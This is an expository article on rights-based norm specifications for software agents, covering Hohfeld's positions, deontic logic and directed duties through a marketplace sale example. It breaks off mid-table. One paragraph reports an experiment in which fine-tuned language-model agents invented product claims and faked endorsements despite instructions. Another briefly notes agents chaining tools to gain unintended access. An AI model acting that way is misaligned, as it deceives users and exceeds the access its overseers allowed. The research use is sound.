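# Rights-based specifications of norms for autonomous agents that act for their owners

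## Agents, owners and norms: the background

A rights-based specification of norms describes how software agents ought to treat one another by setting out what each party may demand of another, what it may do, and which of these relations it can change. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue goals set by its owner, the person or organisation it acts for. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent may be able to break it. These specifications borrow their concepts from legal theory and their notation from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Most of the computer scientists who write them work in normative multi-agent systems, the study of groups of agents under explicit norms.

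### A sale between two agents

In a small example sale, Ada wants some goods and sends a buying agent, a, to find them. Ben has such goods and leaves the selling to his own agent, b. The two agents meet in an online marketplace, m, and agree that a will pay 100 euros by day 3 and b will deliver the goods by day 5.

Ada and Ben both want the sale, but Ada would rather see the goods before she pays, and Ben would rather have the money before he ships. Each agent works for its own owner. The marketplace operator wrote neither program and cannot inspect either. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable specification of open multi-agent systems*, call a system like this "open" because parties with competing interests develop the agents and nobody has access to an agent's internal state. Agents may break the system's rules by accident or on purpose. Agent a may run out of money, lose track of the date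 through a bug, or find a cheaper seller on day 2 and drop b.

Agents can break norms even when they have been told what the norms are. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put language-model agents into three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services, and a shared fishery. Every agent's prompt included the norms of its setting. Half of the agents in each population were "bad" agents. Some of these were models fine-tuned on unrelated material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, while the matching "good" agents were fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. The bad agents broke the norms far more often, for example by inventing product claims and faking user endorsements, although their instructions told them to comply. The experiment shows that a model fine-tuned on material unrelated to a norm can break that norm despite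 being instructed to follow it. It does not estimate how often commercial agents misbehave, because Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents deliberately.

Norms also take effort to write and maintain. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, consider them worthwhile where agents with different owners come and go, may be malicious or incompetent, and meet repeatedly in the same kind of transaction. A marketplace that hosts thousands of sales like the one between a and b has a reason to make this effort, which a single sale would not justify.

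### Regimentation and enforcement

The operator of m can prevent breaches by regimentation, which means building the system so that no agent can break the norm. The alternative is enforcement, where agents can break the norm but somebody detects breaches and responds to them, for instance with a fine or an expulsion. Noriega and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with first drawing this distinction for computer systems. They remark that a constraint no agent can violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

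Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, define the difference between regimentation and sanctions precisely. They model a system as a set of states with transitions between them. A path through the states is one possible course of events, and a norm specifies which paths violate it. In the sale, these include every path on which day 3 passes without payment. Regimentation makes the violating paths inaccessible, while a sanction leaves them accessible but penalises the agent for taking them.

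Not every norm allows the choice. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can refuse to let an account go below zero but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. In the sale, if Ada keeps a balance with the marketplace, m can set aside 100 euros when the agents agree and pass the money on on day 3. But m cannot ensure delivery, because the goods are in Ben's storeroom and m does not control them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly observe that no one can regiment the norm to return a library book within two weeks.

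Where both methods are available, regimentation is commonly thought to make a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Grossi and colleagues report this view and add that researchers have seldom studied such assumptions formally. The sale shows how flexibility might be lost. Suppose that Ben's storeroom floods on day 2 and ruins the goods. If m has regimented the payment, the money still goes to Ben on day 3, whereas an agent able to withhold it could have waited for an explanation.

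Grossi and colleagues describe a method between the two, in which the system lets an action through, checks a condition later, and undoes the action if the condition fails. Their example is a ban on throwing a six. Strict regimentation would have to forbid throwing the die at all. With the later check, the system can allow the throw and cancel it if a six comes up. Similarly, m could let the payment go through and reverse it if no goods have arrived by the end of day 5.

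Regimentation also works only if the builder has thought of every route to the forbidden result. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) cite the July 2026 incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They use it to illustrate how agents permitted to use tools for a task may chain the effects of those tools and gain access that the designers never intended. For reasons like this, most of the literature treats norms as something agents can break. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) call norms soft constraints. They quote an earlier definition by Jones and José Carmo, under which a system of norms must allow for violations of obligations "or of agents' rights".

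### Hohfeld's eight positions

The everyday word "right" is too imprecise to use in a specification. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example from Hungary, where citizens have a right to know what assets their politicians have declared. Members of parliament must publish their declarations without being asked, while local representatives must do so only if a citizen asks. In ordinary speech the citizen has the same right in both cases, but she can simply expect members of parliament to publish, whereas she can create a duty for local representatives to publish by asking.

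The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations, and he proposed eight terms to distinguish them. He used "right" for what the table calls a claim and "privilege" for a liberty.

| Position | Meaning | In the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a right that another party do or not do something | After the agreement, b has a claim that a pay 100 euros by day 3. |
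| Duty | what the other party then owes | a owes b 100 euros by day 3. |
| Liberty | the absence of a duty to another party not to do something | a is free, as far as b is concerned, to buy more of the same goods elsewhere. |
| No-claim | the absence of a claim | b cannot demand that a refrain from buying elsewhere. |
| Power | the capacity to change rights and duties by a recognised act | When b has made an offer, a can create the duties to pay and to deliver by accepting it. |
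| Liability | exposure to another party's power | When b has made an offer, b will come under a duty to deliver if a accepts. |
| Immunity | protection from having one's rights and duties changed by another party | After the agreement, a's debt stays at 100 euros whatever b announces. |
| Disability | the absence of a power | b cannot raise the price to 120 euros by its own declaration. |

The rows go in pairs, and each pair is one relation described from its two ends. Agent b's claim to the money and a's duty to pay it are the same fact. Hohfeld called such pairs correlatives. He also listed opposites, such as duty and liberty, and here the content needs care. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, writes the relationships in a form like this, where F is some action and ¬ means "not":

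Claim(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F)

Liberty(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F)

A liberty to do F is therefore the absence of a duty to refrain from F. It is compatible with a duty to do F. For example, agent a owes b the payment and is also at liberty, towards b, to make it. Sergot points out an asymmetry in the scheme, which Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl had noticed before him. A claim and its correlative duty both concern F, but the correlative of a liberty to do F is a no-claim concerning not-F. Readers of Hohfeld can tolerate this, but it is a nuisance for anyone who wants a program to reason with the positions.

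Claims, duties, liberties and no-claims describe the relation between two parties at a given moment. Powers, liabilities, immunities and disabilities concern who can change that relation. An agreement such as the sale combines both kinds.

### Obligation, permission and action in symbols

Sergot's account uses a small formal language with three operators:

- O stands for "it is obligatory that".
- P stands for "it is permitted that".
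- E_x stands for "agent x sees to it that".

PA is shorthand for ¬O¬A, meaning that A is permitted when its negation is not obligatory. The operator E_x describes successful action, so if E_x A is true, A is also true. The operator does not specify how x brought A about. For Sergot's purposes, it also does not matter whether x acted knowingly or intentionally, which is convenient when x is a program because people disagree about whether programs intend anything.

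Let *paid* stand for the statement that the 100 euros reach b by day 3. Three formulas about the sale then read as follows.

- O E_a *paid*: "It is obligatory that a sees to it that the 100 euros reach b by day 3."
- ¬P E_b ¬*paid*: "It is not permitted that b sees to it that the 100 euros do not reach b by day 3." Agent b may not block the transfer and then complain that the money is late.
- P ¬E_m *paid*: "It is permitted that m does not see to it that the 100 euros reach b by day 3." The marketplace need not pay in a's place.

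In the logic that Sergot uses, a's obligation implies that b is forbidden to block the transfer. If a sees to it that the money arrives, then it arrives, so O E_a *paid* implies O *paid*. The money cannot arrive if b sees to it that it does not, so O ¬E_b ¬*paid* also holds. By the definition of P, this is the same as ¬P E_b ¬*paid*. The same argument applies to any other agent in b's place, such as Ada's bank or a stranger on the network.

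O E_a *paid* does not imply that the marketplace, m, is free not to pay. The marketplace could be obliged to see to the payment too, permitted but not obliged to do so, or forbidden to do so. Whoever specifies the marketplace has to choose one of these. Sergot finds the same three possibilities for a second person when a borrower has to return a library book.

The example shows three limits of the notation. It has no symbol for time, so the deadline is hidden inside the meaning of *paid*. It also has no symbol for power. Finally, O E_a *paid* includes a but does not show that the money is owed to b.

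### What makes a specification rights-based

Unlike a plain list of rules, a rights-based specification includes the creditor. Dell'Anna and colleagues write a norm as a list of four items: the condition under which it applies, what is obligatory or prohibited, a deadline, and a sanction. One of their examples is a fine of 10,000 euros for cars that exceed 15 km/h on a certain road. Agent a's side of the sale fits this form, but the form has no slot for the creditor, b. The condition is that the agreement exists, the obligation is to pay, the deadline is day 3, and the sanction is whatever m charges for late payment.

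The four-part norm is sufficient for a speed limit, since no other driver can excuse the speeding car. In the sale, however, b's role matters. Suppose that on day 2 Ben's agent tells Ada's agent that payment on day 6 is acceptable. Under the four-part norm, a payment on day 6 is still a violation. If the specification instead states that a owes the money to b, and that b has the power to release a from the deadline, then a payment on day 6 is not a violation.

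Adding the condition "unless b has agreed to wait" repairs the rule, but it gives b a power without calling it one, and the writer of a rule list must remember to do the same in every other rule where somebody might consent, waive or complain. A rights-based specification states directly who owes what to whom, who is free towards whom, and who can change these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a claim as a duty that one party has to another. Markovich and colleagues express this in symbols by attaching both parties' names to the operator O.

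At least one working programming language, eFLINT, follows the same pattern. According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), every duty in eFLINT links the party that must act to a party that can claim the benefit, and every power links the party that exercises it to a party that receives the effects. None of this settles whether "a owes b" binds the two programs or the people behind them. Noriega and colleagues hold that in commerce the rules apply to the people.

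### How rights entered agent research

Hohfeld wrote about courts and contracts. Kanger later began to restate Hohfeld's distinctions in modal logic, and Lindahl refined the result in 1977. Sergot argues that the concepts turn up wherever agents interact in an organised way, not only in law. On that view, it is natural to apply them to software agents.

Christen Krogh of the University of Oslo presented the subject to agent researchers in *The Rights of Agents* (1995), a paper for a workshop in Montreal on agent theories, architectures and languages. In 1998 Michael Huhns and Munindar Singh explained Hohfeld's terms to a wider audience of internet developers in a magazine column. One of their examples was an agent that offers to buy a product and must then pay the amount it offered, unless the seller releases it. At the time, they knew of no implemented system on the Web that used Hohfeld's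 concepts. *Hohfeld in cyberspace and other applications of normative reasoning in agent technology* (Krogh and Herrestad, 1999) proposed uses for deontic logic in languages for programming agents and for communication between agents, with examples from electronic commerce and software for cooperative work.

The approach is still in use. Marino and colleagues apply duty and power to present-day AI agents. In their example, which is similar to Ada and Ben's, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell, and the broker's creditor may seize them if the broker becomes insolvent. They find that the frameworks under active development still concentrate on obligation and permission and neglect power.

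## Claims and duties: to whom is a duty owed?

In the sale, Ben's agent b has to deliver the goods by day 5. This duty is O E_b *delivered*, where *delivered* stands for the statement that the goods reach Ada by then. Like O E_a *paid*, the formula leaves out the creditor, which here is Ada's agent a.

### What disappears with the creditor

Suppose that day 5 passes and the goods have not arrived. Agent a asks for a refund. Agent c, which tried to buy the same goods but came too late, also complains. An ordinary marketplace would accept a's complaint and reject c's, and it would let only a extend the deadline. Any refund would go to Ada, and if the dispute reached a court, Ada could expect to win but c's owner could not.

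The marketplace's software can determine from O E_b *delivered* alone that b has broken a norm, but not whose complaint to accept, whose waiver to honour or where to send the refund. The formula omits the counterparty, the agent to whom b owes the duty, who has a place in the relation that no other agent shares. Sergot counts this omission among the main shortcomings of the theory of normative positions, a project begun by Kanger and Lindahl to list every consistent combination of obligations and permissions between agents.

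Adding more formulas of the same kind does not show to whom a duty is owed. One of Kanger's types of right combines two obligations, one on each party: O E_b *delivered* ∧ O E_a *delivered*. Both agents must then see to the delivery, b perhaps by shipping the goods and a by supplying an address. But b might owe its part to the marketplace and a might owe its part to Ada, rather than to each other. *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (Markovich, 2019) recounts that Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh called this problem a "loss of direction".

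Some obligations are owed to no one and need only somebody who has to comply. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* calls these "obligations period" and contrasts them with directed obligations. Breaching either kind is wrong, but breaching a directed obligation also wrongs a particular person. Obligations in trade are normally directed. In *A Logical Model of Directed Obligations and Permissions to Support Electronic Contracting*, Tan and Thoen (1998) required contracting software to show, in its model of a contract, who owes each obligation to whom, such as the buyer owing payment to the seller.

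### The counterparty as the one who can complain

One account identifies the party to whom a duty is owed by what that party can do if the duty is breached. Carl Wellman wrote in 1989 that in law one owes a duty to whoever has the legal power to start proceedings to enforce it. Makinson (1986), in *On the formal representation of rights relations*, had suggested a similar test, which Sergot quotes: under a code of norms, x bears an obligation to y that F if and only if, if F is not true, y has the power to initiate legal action against x for the failure. For a moral code, Makinson replaced this power with an entitlement to complain.

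The test gives the right answer for a, which can file a complaint if the goods do not come, but the wrong answer for c. Suppose the marketplace has a complaint form open to every registered agent. Then c can accuse b of not delivering, although b never promised c anything. If the power to start a case were sufficient for being owed a duty, b would owe the delivery to every registered agent, including c. The same problem arises with courts, because people can bring speculative or frivolous suits. Sergot concludes that the definition needs something more, such as a reasonable expectation of success, but finds it very unclear how to define that.

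Directed duty could instead be defined in terms of standing, so that c can send a demand but lacks the standing to make it. This definition would first need to explain how one person gains the authority to demand an action of another, which Gilbert's *Rights and Demands* treats as the central question about rights. In the sale, the obvious answer is that a has standing because b owes it the goods, but that would make the definition circular.

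Makinson himself noticed another difficulty, which concerns the words "in the case that". In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose that b delivers on time. Then "if b does not deliver, y can sue b" is true for every y, including agents with no connection to the delivery. By the definition, b would have owed the delivery to all of them.

### The counterparty as the one who benefits

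Herrestad and Krogh took the other main approach in *Obligations directed from bearers to counterparties* (1995). They added indices to O for the party that bears the obligation and for the counterparty, and took the counterparty to be the beneficiary. In Sergot's version of the notation, b's duty becomes

O_{b→a} E_b *delivered*

According to Markovich, they kept a form of obligation without a counterparty alongside the double-indexed form, for cases where it is uncertain who the counterparty is or whether there is one.

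The index records the creditor, which is enough for the marketplace to decide where to send a refund, but it does not specify what makes somebody a beneficiary. Suppose Ada is buying the goods as a birthday present for her friend Cleo, and a gives b Cleo's address. Cleo will benefit most from the delivery. Yet a made the agreement, and one would expect a, not Cleo, to be able to cancel it, accept a later date or correct the address. If b owed the delivery to Cleo because she benefits from it, she could release b from a contract she knows nothing about.

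Sergot anticipates part of this objection. On his reading, the counterparty benefits from the obligation itself, not necessarily from what it requires. Ada qualifies as a counterparty because b's obligation to deliver lets her plan the birthday around the delivery. But Cleo also qualifies, because the obligation makes b more likely to deliver her present.

The two accounts give different answers about the gift, because a can complain but Cleo benefits. Sergot regards claimant and beneficiary as two useful notions that sometimes pick out the same party, and sees no need to choose between them. Markovich thinks the division is artificial and observes that it has made no difference to the formulas the two camps write.

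In *Two concepts of directed obligation*, de Kenessey (2024) draws a similar distinction. He argues that phrases like "X is obligated to Y" stand for two separate relations. In his example, my obligation to you not to read your diary may mean that a moral constraint gives me a reason not to read it that does not depend on the consequences, or it may mean that I am accountable to you. The relations often go together, but he argues that either can hold without the other. If he is right, a specification for agents should not rely on one index to settle every question. It has to state separately who may complain, who may waive the duty and who receives the refund, even if the buyer fills all three roles in most sales.

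### Lindahl's reduction

Lars Lindahl proposed a definition in 1994 that avoids the choice between claimant and beneficiary. He adapted an idea of the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who had translated statements about obligation into statements about necessity. Anderson used a constant, S, for "something bad has occurred", meaning that there has been a violation. To say that F is obligatory is then to say that, necessarily, if F fails, S is true. With □ for "necessarily":

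O F ↔ □(¬F → S)

¬□S

The second line excludes the case in which a violation is unavoidable whatever anyone does.

Lindahl replaced the general S with a statement about two parties. W(y, x) means that y "is wronged by" x. As Sergot presents the definition, x owes y that F when, necessarily, if F fails, x wrongs y:

O_{x→y} F =def □(¬F → W(y, x))

One axiom connects the two levels: W(y, x) → S, for all x and y. If anybody wrongs anybody, something bad has occurred.

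A directed duty therefore implies a plain obligation. Let D stand for E_b *delivered*, and suppose b owes D to a.

1. □(¬D → W(a, b)), by Lindahl's definition.
2. □(W(a, b) → S), because the axiom holds in every possible case.
3. □(¬D → S), from lines 1 and 2.
4. O D, by Anderson's translation.

The reverse does not hold. From O D one learns that non-delivery is a violation, but not that it wrongs a.

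Directed duties also cannot conflict. If x owes y that F, then z cannot owe w that not-F, whether the four parties are different or overlap.

1. □(¬F → W(y, x)), from x's duty.
2. □(F → W(w, z)), from z's duty.
3. □(¬F → S) and □(F → S), by the axiom.
4. □S, because F is either true or false.

Line 4 contradicts ¬□S, so the two duties cannot both exist.

The definition cannot distinguish creditors from other people when a norm is regimented so that the debtor cannot default. If the marketplace holds Ada's money and pays it out automatically, non-payment is impossible. The statement "if the money is not paid, a wrongs y" is then true in every possible case for any y, because its first part is never true. By the definition, a therefore owes the payment to every stranger as much as to Ben's agent.

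Lindahl also takes the notion of wronging as given, so one must know whether non-delivery wrongs Ada, Cleo or both before applying his definition to the birthday present. Some philosophers deny that wrongs and claims match in this way. Jonker (2017), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, traces the idea back to Jeremy Bentham and discusses counterexamples by Nicolas Cornell and Johann Frick. Cleo might be a counterexample of this type. If b's failure wrongs her although she never had a claim to the present, Lindahl's definition would give her a claim that she lacks. Jonker defends the match by arguing that claims and duties can be more or less abstract, so that someone may hold a claim in a general or unspecified form. The dispute is less pressing for a marketplace, because its operator can stipulate which failures wrong whom and then use the definition to work out who has a claim.

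### The creditor's duty not to obstruct

As with the payment, b's obligation to deliver implies that nobody, a included, may block the delivery. Lindahl's approach can add that a owes this duty to b:

O_{b→a} E_b *delivered* → O_{a→b} ¬E_a ¬*delivered*

The definition alone does not yield this result. Lindahl suggested a further principle that if x itself sees to it that y wrongs x, then x wrongs y, or in symbols, □(E_x W(x, y) → W(y, x)). The proof also needs some general properties of E and □, which Sergot omits for brevity. It is enough to assume that whoever sees to something also sees to its necessary consequences, so that if □(A → B), then □(E_x A → E_x B). The derivation then goes as follows.

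1. □(¬E_b *delivered* → W(a, b)), from b's duty.
2. □(¬*delivered* → W(a, b)), because b cannot have seen to a delivery that did not happen.
3. □(E_a ¬*delivered* → E_a W(a, b)), by the property of E.
4. □(E_a W(a, b) → W(b, a)), by Lindahl's principle.
5. □(E_a ¬*delivered* → W(b, a)), from lines 3 and 4. By definition, this is a's duty to b not to block the delivery.

Line 3 uses a strong property of E. Anything inevitable is a necessary consequence of everything, so an agent that sees to anything would also see to it that two and two make four. A more careful version would apply only to consequences that were not already inevitable. The creditor's duty would then have exceptions. For example, if a flood had ruined the goods on day 2, a's wrong address on day 4 would not have caused the failure.

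Even if one accepts every assumption, another problem arises when a gives a false address on purpose. By line 5, a wrongs b. But line 2 still holds, so b also wrongs a by failing to deliver. Lindahl's principle adds one wrong without cancelling the other. An operator who refunded every wronged agent would therefore refund a, which caused the failure. To prevent this, b's duty needs a condition, such as that b must deliver unless a obstructs delivery.

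### One cello and two buyers

Selling the same thing twice creates a hard case for the proof that duties never conflict. Suppose b sells an old cello to a on day 1. On day 2, because of a fault or to make more money, b sells the same cello to c, which has no information about the first sale. Both buyers have a valid agreement, and both seem to have a claim that b deliver the cello by day 5.

Let A mean that b delivers the cello to a's owner by the deadline, and C that b delivers it to c's owner by the deadline. Since there is only one cello, A and C cannot both be true. If b owes A to a and C to c, then b necessarily wrongs at least one of them. By the axiom that every wrong is a violation, S would then be necessary, which contradicts ¬□S. So in Lindahl's system, at least one of the two claims does not exist. The logic does not determine which, and neither buyer would accept that their own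 claim was the one that didn't exist.

If □ expresses only logical necessity, it does not cover this case, because it is logically possible, though physically impossible, for both owners to receive the cello. But the problem still arises if the agreements directly contradict each other. Suppose b promises a to deliver the cello to Ada and promises c not to deliver it to Ada. These duties have the form F and not-F, so the proof applies under any reading of □.

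A better reply is that b perhaps owes each buyer either the cello or compensation. Then b can satisfy both buyers by delivering to one and paying the other. The drawback is that b does nothing wrong by selling twice, and a has no claim to the cello itself. A milder change uses Jonker's distinction between general and specific claims. If each buyer has a claim to some cello of a certain make, b can buy a second one. This works for factory goods but not for a unique instrument.

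*Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation* (Attie-Picker 2023) rejects the inference from "X is obligated to Y" to "Y has an entitlement against X". On that view, b could have an obligation to each buyer without both buyers being entitled to the cello. But the contradiction in Lindahl's system arises from b's two duties, so it would remain unless one also changed the logic of the duties. Rejecting the inference would also mean giving up Hohfeld's principle that a claim and its duty are the same relation.

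Another possibility is to make duties defeasible, so that an agreement creates a duty unless something overrides it. A rule might give priority to the earlier sale, in which case b should deliver the cello to the first buyer. The second agreement would normally create a duty to deliver to c, but that conclusion would be withdrawn once the first sale was known. Since b would then have no duty to c to breach, a separate rule would be needed to explain why c should receive compensation.

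A weaker deontic logic could keep both duties. Standard deontic logic contains the principle that if A is obligatory and C is obligatory, then "A and C" is obligatory. Sergot acknowledges that critics can call this principle simplistic. Without it, O A and O C do not imply an obligation to do the impossible. Lindahl's reduction, however, includes the principle, because if failure of A leads to a violation and failure of C leads to a violation, then failure of "A and C" does too. Dropping the principle therefore requires changing the reduction.

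The smallest change is to apply the ban on unavoidable wrongs to each pair of parties separately, replacing ¬□S with ¬□W(y, x) for every x and y. This means that no party inevitably wrongs any particular other party. In the double sale, b can avoid wronging a by delivering to a, and can avoid wronging c by delivering to c. It cannot avoid both wrongs, but the new assumption does not require that. The assumption still rules out contradictory duties of b to the same buyer. The change requires giving up the step from directed duties to plain obligations. Otherwise S would still be necessary, and by Anderson's translation every act would be obligatory. This seems reasonable for a marketplace, where the operator needs a record of both claims to decide what b owes the disappointed buyer, but does not need the verdict that b ought, all things considered, to deliver to one of them.

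### Markovich's account of claim and duty

Markovich attaches both parties to each duty from the beginning. In her notation, where CR_a means that a has a claim, the correlative pair reads:

CR_a E_b *delivered* ↔ O_{b→a} E_b *delivered*

She also gives a direction to the other Hohfeldian positions, including powers. Her models contain a separate set of acceptable outcomes for each ordered pair of agents. Agent b owes something to agent a if it is true in every outcome acceptable for the pair (b, a). Each pair must have at least one acceptable outcome, but different pairs need not share any.

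These models allow the double sale. Ada receives the cello in every outcome acceptable for b and a, and c's owner receives it in every outcome acceptable for b and c. The definitions do not require any outcome to be acceptable for both pairs. Neither duty becomes an obligation without a creditor, because Markovich derives an undirected duty only from a duty owed to everybody. Lindahl's system lacks this pair-by-pair treatment.

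To say what a directed duty amounts to, Markovich starts from Makinson's test but removes the power to sue. She introduces an agent j for the judiciary and an operator C, where CF means that the failure of F has been compensated. Her formula for the sale would be:

O_{b→a} E_b *delivered* ↔ □(¬E_b *delivered* → CR_a E_j E_b C*delivered*)

In words, b owes a the delivery if and only if it is legally necessary that, whenever b fails to deliver, a has a claim against the judiciary that it make b compensate for the failure. The formula refers to compensation because nobody can enforce the original duty once day 5 has passed. If a court then orders b to hand over the same goods, the delivery will still be late.

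This fixes several problems with Makinson's test. Agent c can still file a frivolous complaint, but it has no claim that the judiciary rule in its favour, so b owes c nothing. A claim to a favourable ruling also explains the expectation of success that Sergot thought was missing. Legal necessity deals with the case in which b delivers on time, because the conditional must now hold in all legally possible cases, including those in which b fails to do so. If b fails, a stranger would have no claim to compensation.

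The change also covers people who hold rights but cannot act on them. A young child can have a claim without the legal capacity to sue. Markovich points out that German, Hungarian, Polish and Spanish law have separate terms for the ability to have rights and the ability to change them, while English legal language is less exact. In other cases, a public authority starts the proceedings and the injured party does not need to do anything. If having a claim meant having the power to sue, neither the child nor the injured party would have one.

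Markovich extends the account to criminal law. Everyone has a claim against everyone else that they not commit felonies, and if someone does, everyone has a claim that the judiciary punish the offender. A marketplace could similarly treat a ban on fake listings as a duty that each agent owes to all the others. On this view, a duty that seems to be owed to no one is owed to very many parties. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar* takes the opposite position, as its title indicates.

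The formula explains one claim by another, since a's claim against b depends on a's claim against the judiciary. Markovich accepts this. She follows Hohfeld in holding that the basic positions cannot be reduced to anything else, and offers conditions for recognising them instead of strict definitions. But if the judiciary fails in its own duty, a would need a further claim against the judiciary about that failure, and so on without end. Markovich suggests either barring the judiciary from the debtor's place in the formula or following the system of appeals, in which a's claim passes to a higher court when the lower one fails, and stops at the highest.

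The account has other limits for use in an agent marketplace. Markovich leaves the meaning of compensation to later work. She also reads "b did not deliver" as a fact that a court has established, so the formula presupposes a working procedure for finding facts. The formula applies only to enforceable rights, and she regards talk of unenforceable legal rights as metaphorical. On this account, two agents that meet outside any platform or legal system would have no claims against each other. For the account to apply within a marketplace's own system, the marketplace has to provide an arbitrator to act as j.

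Markovich uses the system S5 for □, in which whatever is necessary is necessarily so. Since her formula equates a duty with a necessity, b's duty to a must hold in all legally possible cases or in none. This makes sense even for a duty that exists only because two programs agreed on a sale, if "legally possible" means possible given the agreements already in force. A new agreement then changes the range of possible cases. This reading fits Markovich's treatment of power, in which an agent who exercises a power removes some possible cases.

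### Work since Markovich

Later researchers have kept the directed form of duty and looked for logics that support more reasoning with it. In the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), Huimin Dong and co-authors including Markovich explain that the logics of normative positions use a very weak account of action. This prevents unwanted conclusions but also limits what an agent can infer about its own options. Dong and colleagues therefore add rights to a logic of planning in which an agent's beliefs and intentions have dates. In one of their examples, a patient has the right to know his test results so that he can choose a treatment. A buying agent could similarly plan around its claim to a delivery on day 5.

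*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) also includes time. Its logic combines STIT, short for "see to it that", with time steps and obligation, and can express persistent duties. Rong and Ding write a claim and its duty as the same formula, so the two are correlatives by construction.

Combining a STIT logic with Markovich's formula would take some work. Her formula has the judiciary see to it that b sees to something, but Sergot notes that in STIT logics one agent can never do this to another. A claim against the judiciary to make b compensate a would then be a claim to something impossible, and Markovich's models exclude such claims. Under her formula, b could owe a only what b was bound to do anyway. One remedy would be to have the judiciary see to it that a receives compensation, without requiring that b provide it.

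The operator of a marketplace with thousands of agents may also want to write a directed duty once for everyone. *Reasoning with rules and rights* treats general obligations of this kind, such as the rule that every driver must give way to a driver coming from the right. In the ordinary notation, the names of the bearer and counterparty in O_{b→a} are fixed labels, so each sale would need its own formula. The paper's term-modal logic replaces these labels with terms that quantifiers such as "every" can govern. The operator could then state in one formula that every seller owes delivery to its own buyer.

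## Liberties and permissions: what an agent may do

Before the sale, Ada's agent a asks several sellers' agents for their prices. One of the sellers objects, and Ada replies that her agent has a right to compare prices. She could mean any of three things:

- No rule of the marketplace forbids a to compare prices.
- A rule expressly allows a to compare prices.
- The sellers' agents must not prevent a from comparing prices, for instance by blocking its requests.

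If Ada means only that no rule forbids the comparison, or that some rule allows it, a seller's agent can block a's requests without breaking any norm, so she has grounds for complaint only under the stronger meaning.

### Weak and strong permission

Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded deontic logic in 1951, soon noticed that "permitted" had more than one sense. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) quotes his distinction: an act is permitted in the weak sense if it is not forbidden, and in the strong sense if it is "not forbidden but subject to norm". The operator P expresses weak permission.

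With a single authority, strong permission seems to add little. In 1979 David Lewis described a game between a master and a slave in which the master's commands forbid some of the slave's possible acts. The slave may do anything else, so the master never needs to permit anything expressly. The legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio did see a use for express permissions: abolishing an earlier prohibition or making an exception to one. For example, the law forbids killing but permits it in self-defence.

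Eugenio Bulygin showed in 1986 that an express permission can matter even when there is no prohibition to lift. In his example, a king called Rex appoints a Minister who can make laws but cannot alter Rex's own commands and permissions. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, which nobody had forbidden. When the Minister later forbids hunting all week, the ban has no effect on Saturdays because Rex's permission limits what the Minister can forbid.

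A marketplace has the same structure if its operator lets each seller set house rules. If the operator has no rule about comparing prices, a seller can ban it in its own shop. If the operator has expressly allowed it, the seller's ban has no effect. Hansen and van der Torre call a norm weakly redundant if removing it would make no difference to what the present norms require, and strongly redundant if this would remain so whatever norms were added later. The operator's permission is weakly but not strongly redundant. An operator who tidied the rulebook by deleting every rule with no present effect would remove agent a's protection against future bans.

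Logicians are still working out how permissions override obligations. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) study permissions as exceptions to obligations, but leave ranked authorities and the formalisation of rights for later research.

### Rights as strong permissions between agents

Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *Rights, Duties and Commitments Between Agents*, define rights as a new type of strong permission, and duties and commitments as obligations between agents. Their logic separates prescriptive statements, which create norms, from descriptive statements, which report them. For example, "Agent a may compare prices" is prescriptive when the operator announces it as a new rule, but descriptive when another buyer repeats it, in which case it may be mistaken.

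Van der Torre and Tan capture the difference with an update semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the current state. Their logic is also based on preferences, so norms rank possible situations as better or worse. A right on this account is prescriptive, in that it exists because somebody granted it, whereas a weak permission can exist because nobody has made a rule.

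This suits Bulygin's example, where everything depends on whether Rex has spoken. However, an express permission for agent a to compare prices governs only a's conduct, so it does not forbid a seller's agent from blocking the requests. To protect a, the operator has to add a duty on the sellers' agents, which van der Torre and Tan would treat as an obligation between agents.

### Kanger's six positions

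A rule that an agent "may" do something leaves open whether the agent may refrain from it and whether the agent may do the opposite. The theory of normative positions deals with such gaps by a fixed procedure, in which one lists some basic statements, forms every combination of affirming and denying them, and discards the inconsistent ones. Exactly one of the remaining combinations is true in any situation.

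Let L mean that Ben's goods are on the marketplace's public list, and let x be any agent. For one agent, Kanger's basic statements are equivalent to these four:

- P E_x L: x may see to it that the goods are on the list.
- P ¬E_x L: x may refrain from seeing to that.
- P E_x ¬L: x may see to it that the goods are not on the list.
- P ¬E_x ¬L: x may refrain from seeing to that.

Each of the four statements can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. Two principles rule out ten of them. First, for any act, x may do it, or x may refrain from it, or both, since otherwise x would have a duty both to do it and not to do it. Second, nobody can see to both L and ¬L, so if x may see to one, x may refrain from seeing to the other.

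If x may see to L and may also see to ¬L, x may refrain from either, and all four statements are true (K1). If x may see to neither, x may again refrain from both (K2). If x may see to L but not to ¬L, x has a duty if x may not refrain from seeing to L (K3), and a choice if x may refrain (K4). If x may see to ¬L but not to L, the same distinction gives K5 and K6.

| Position | Formula | Example |
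|---|---|---|
| K1 | P E_x L ∧ P E_x ¬L | Ben's agent b may put the goods on the list or take them off. |
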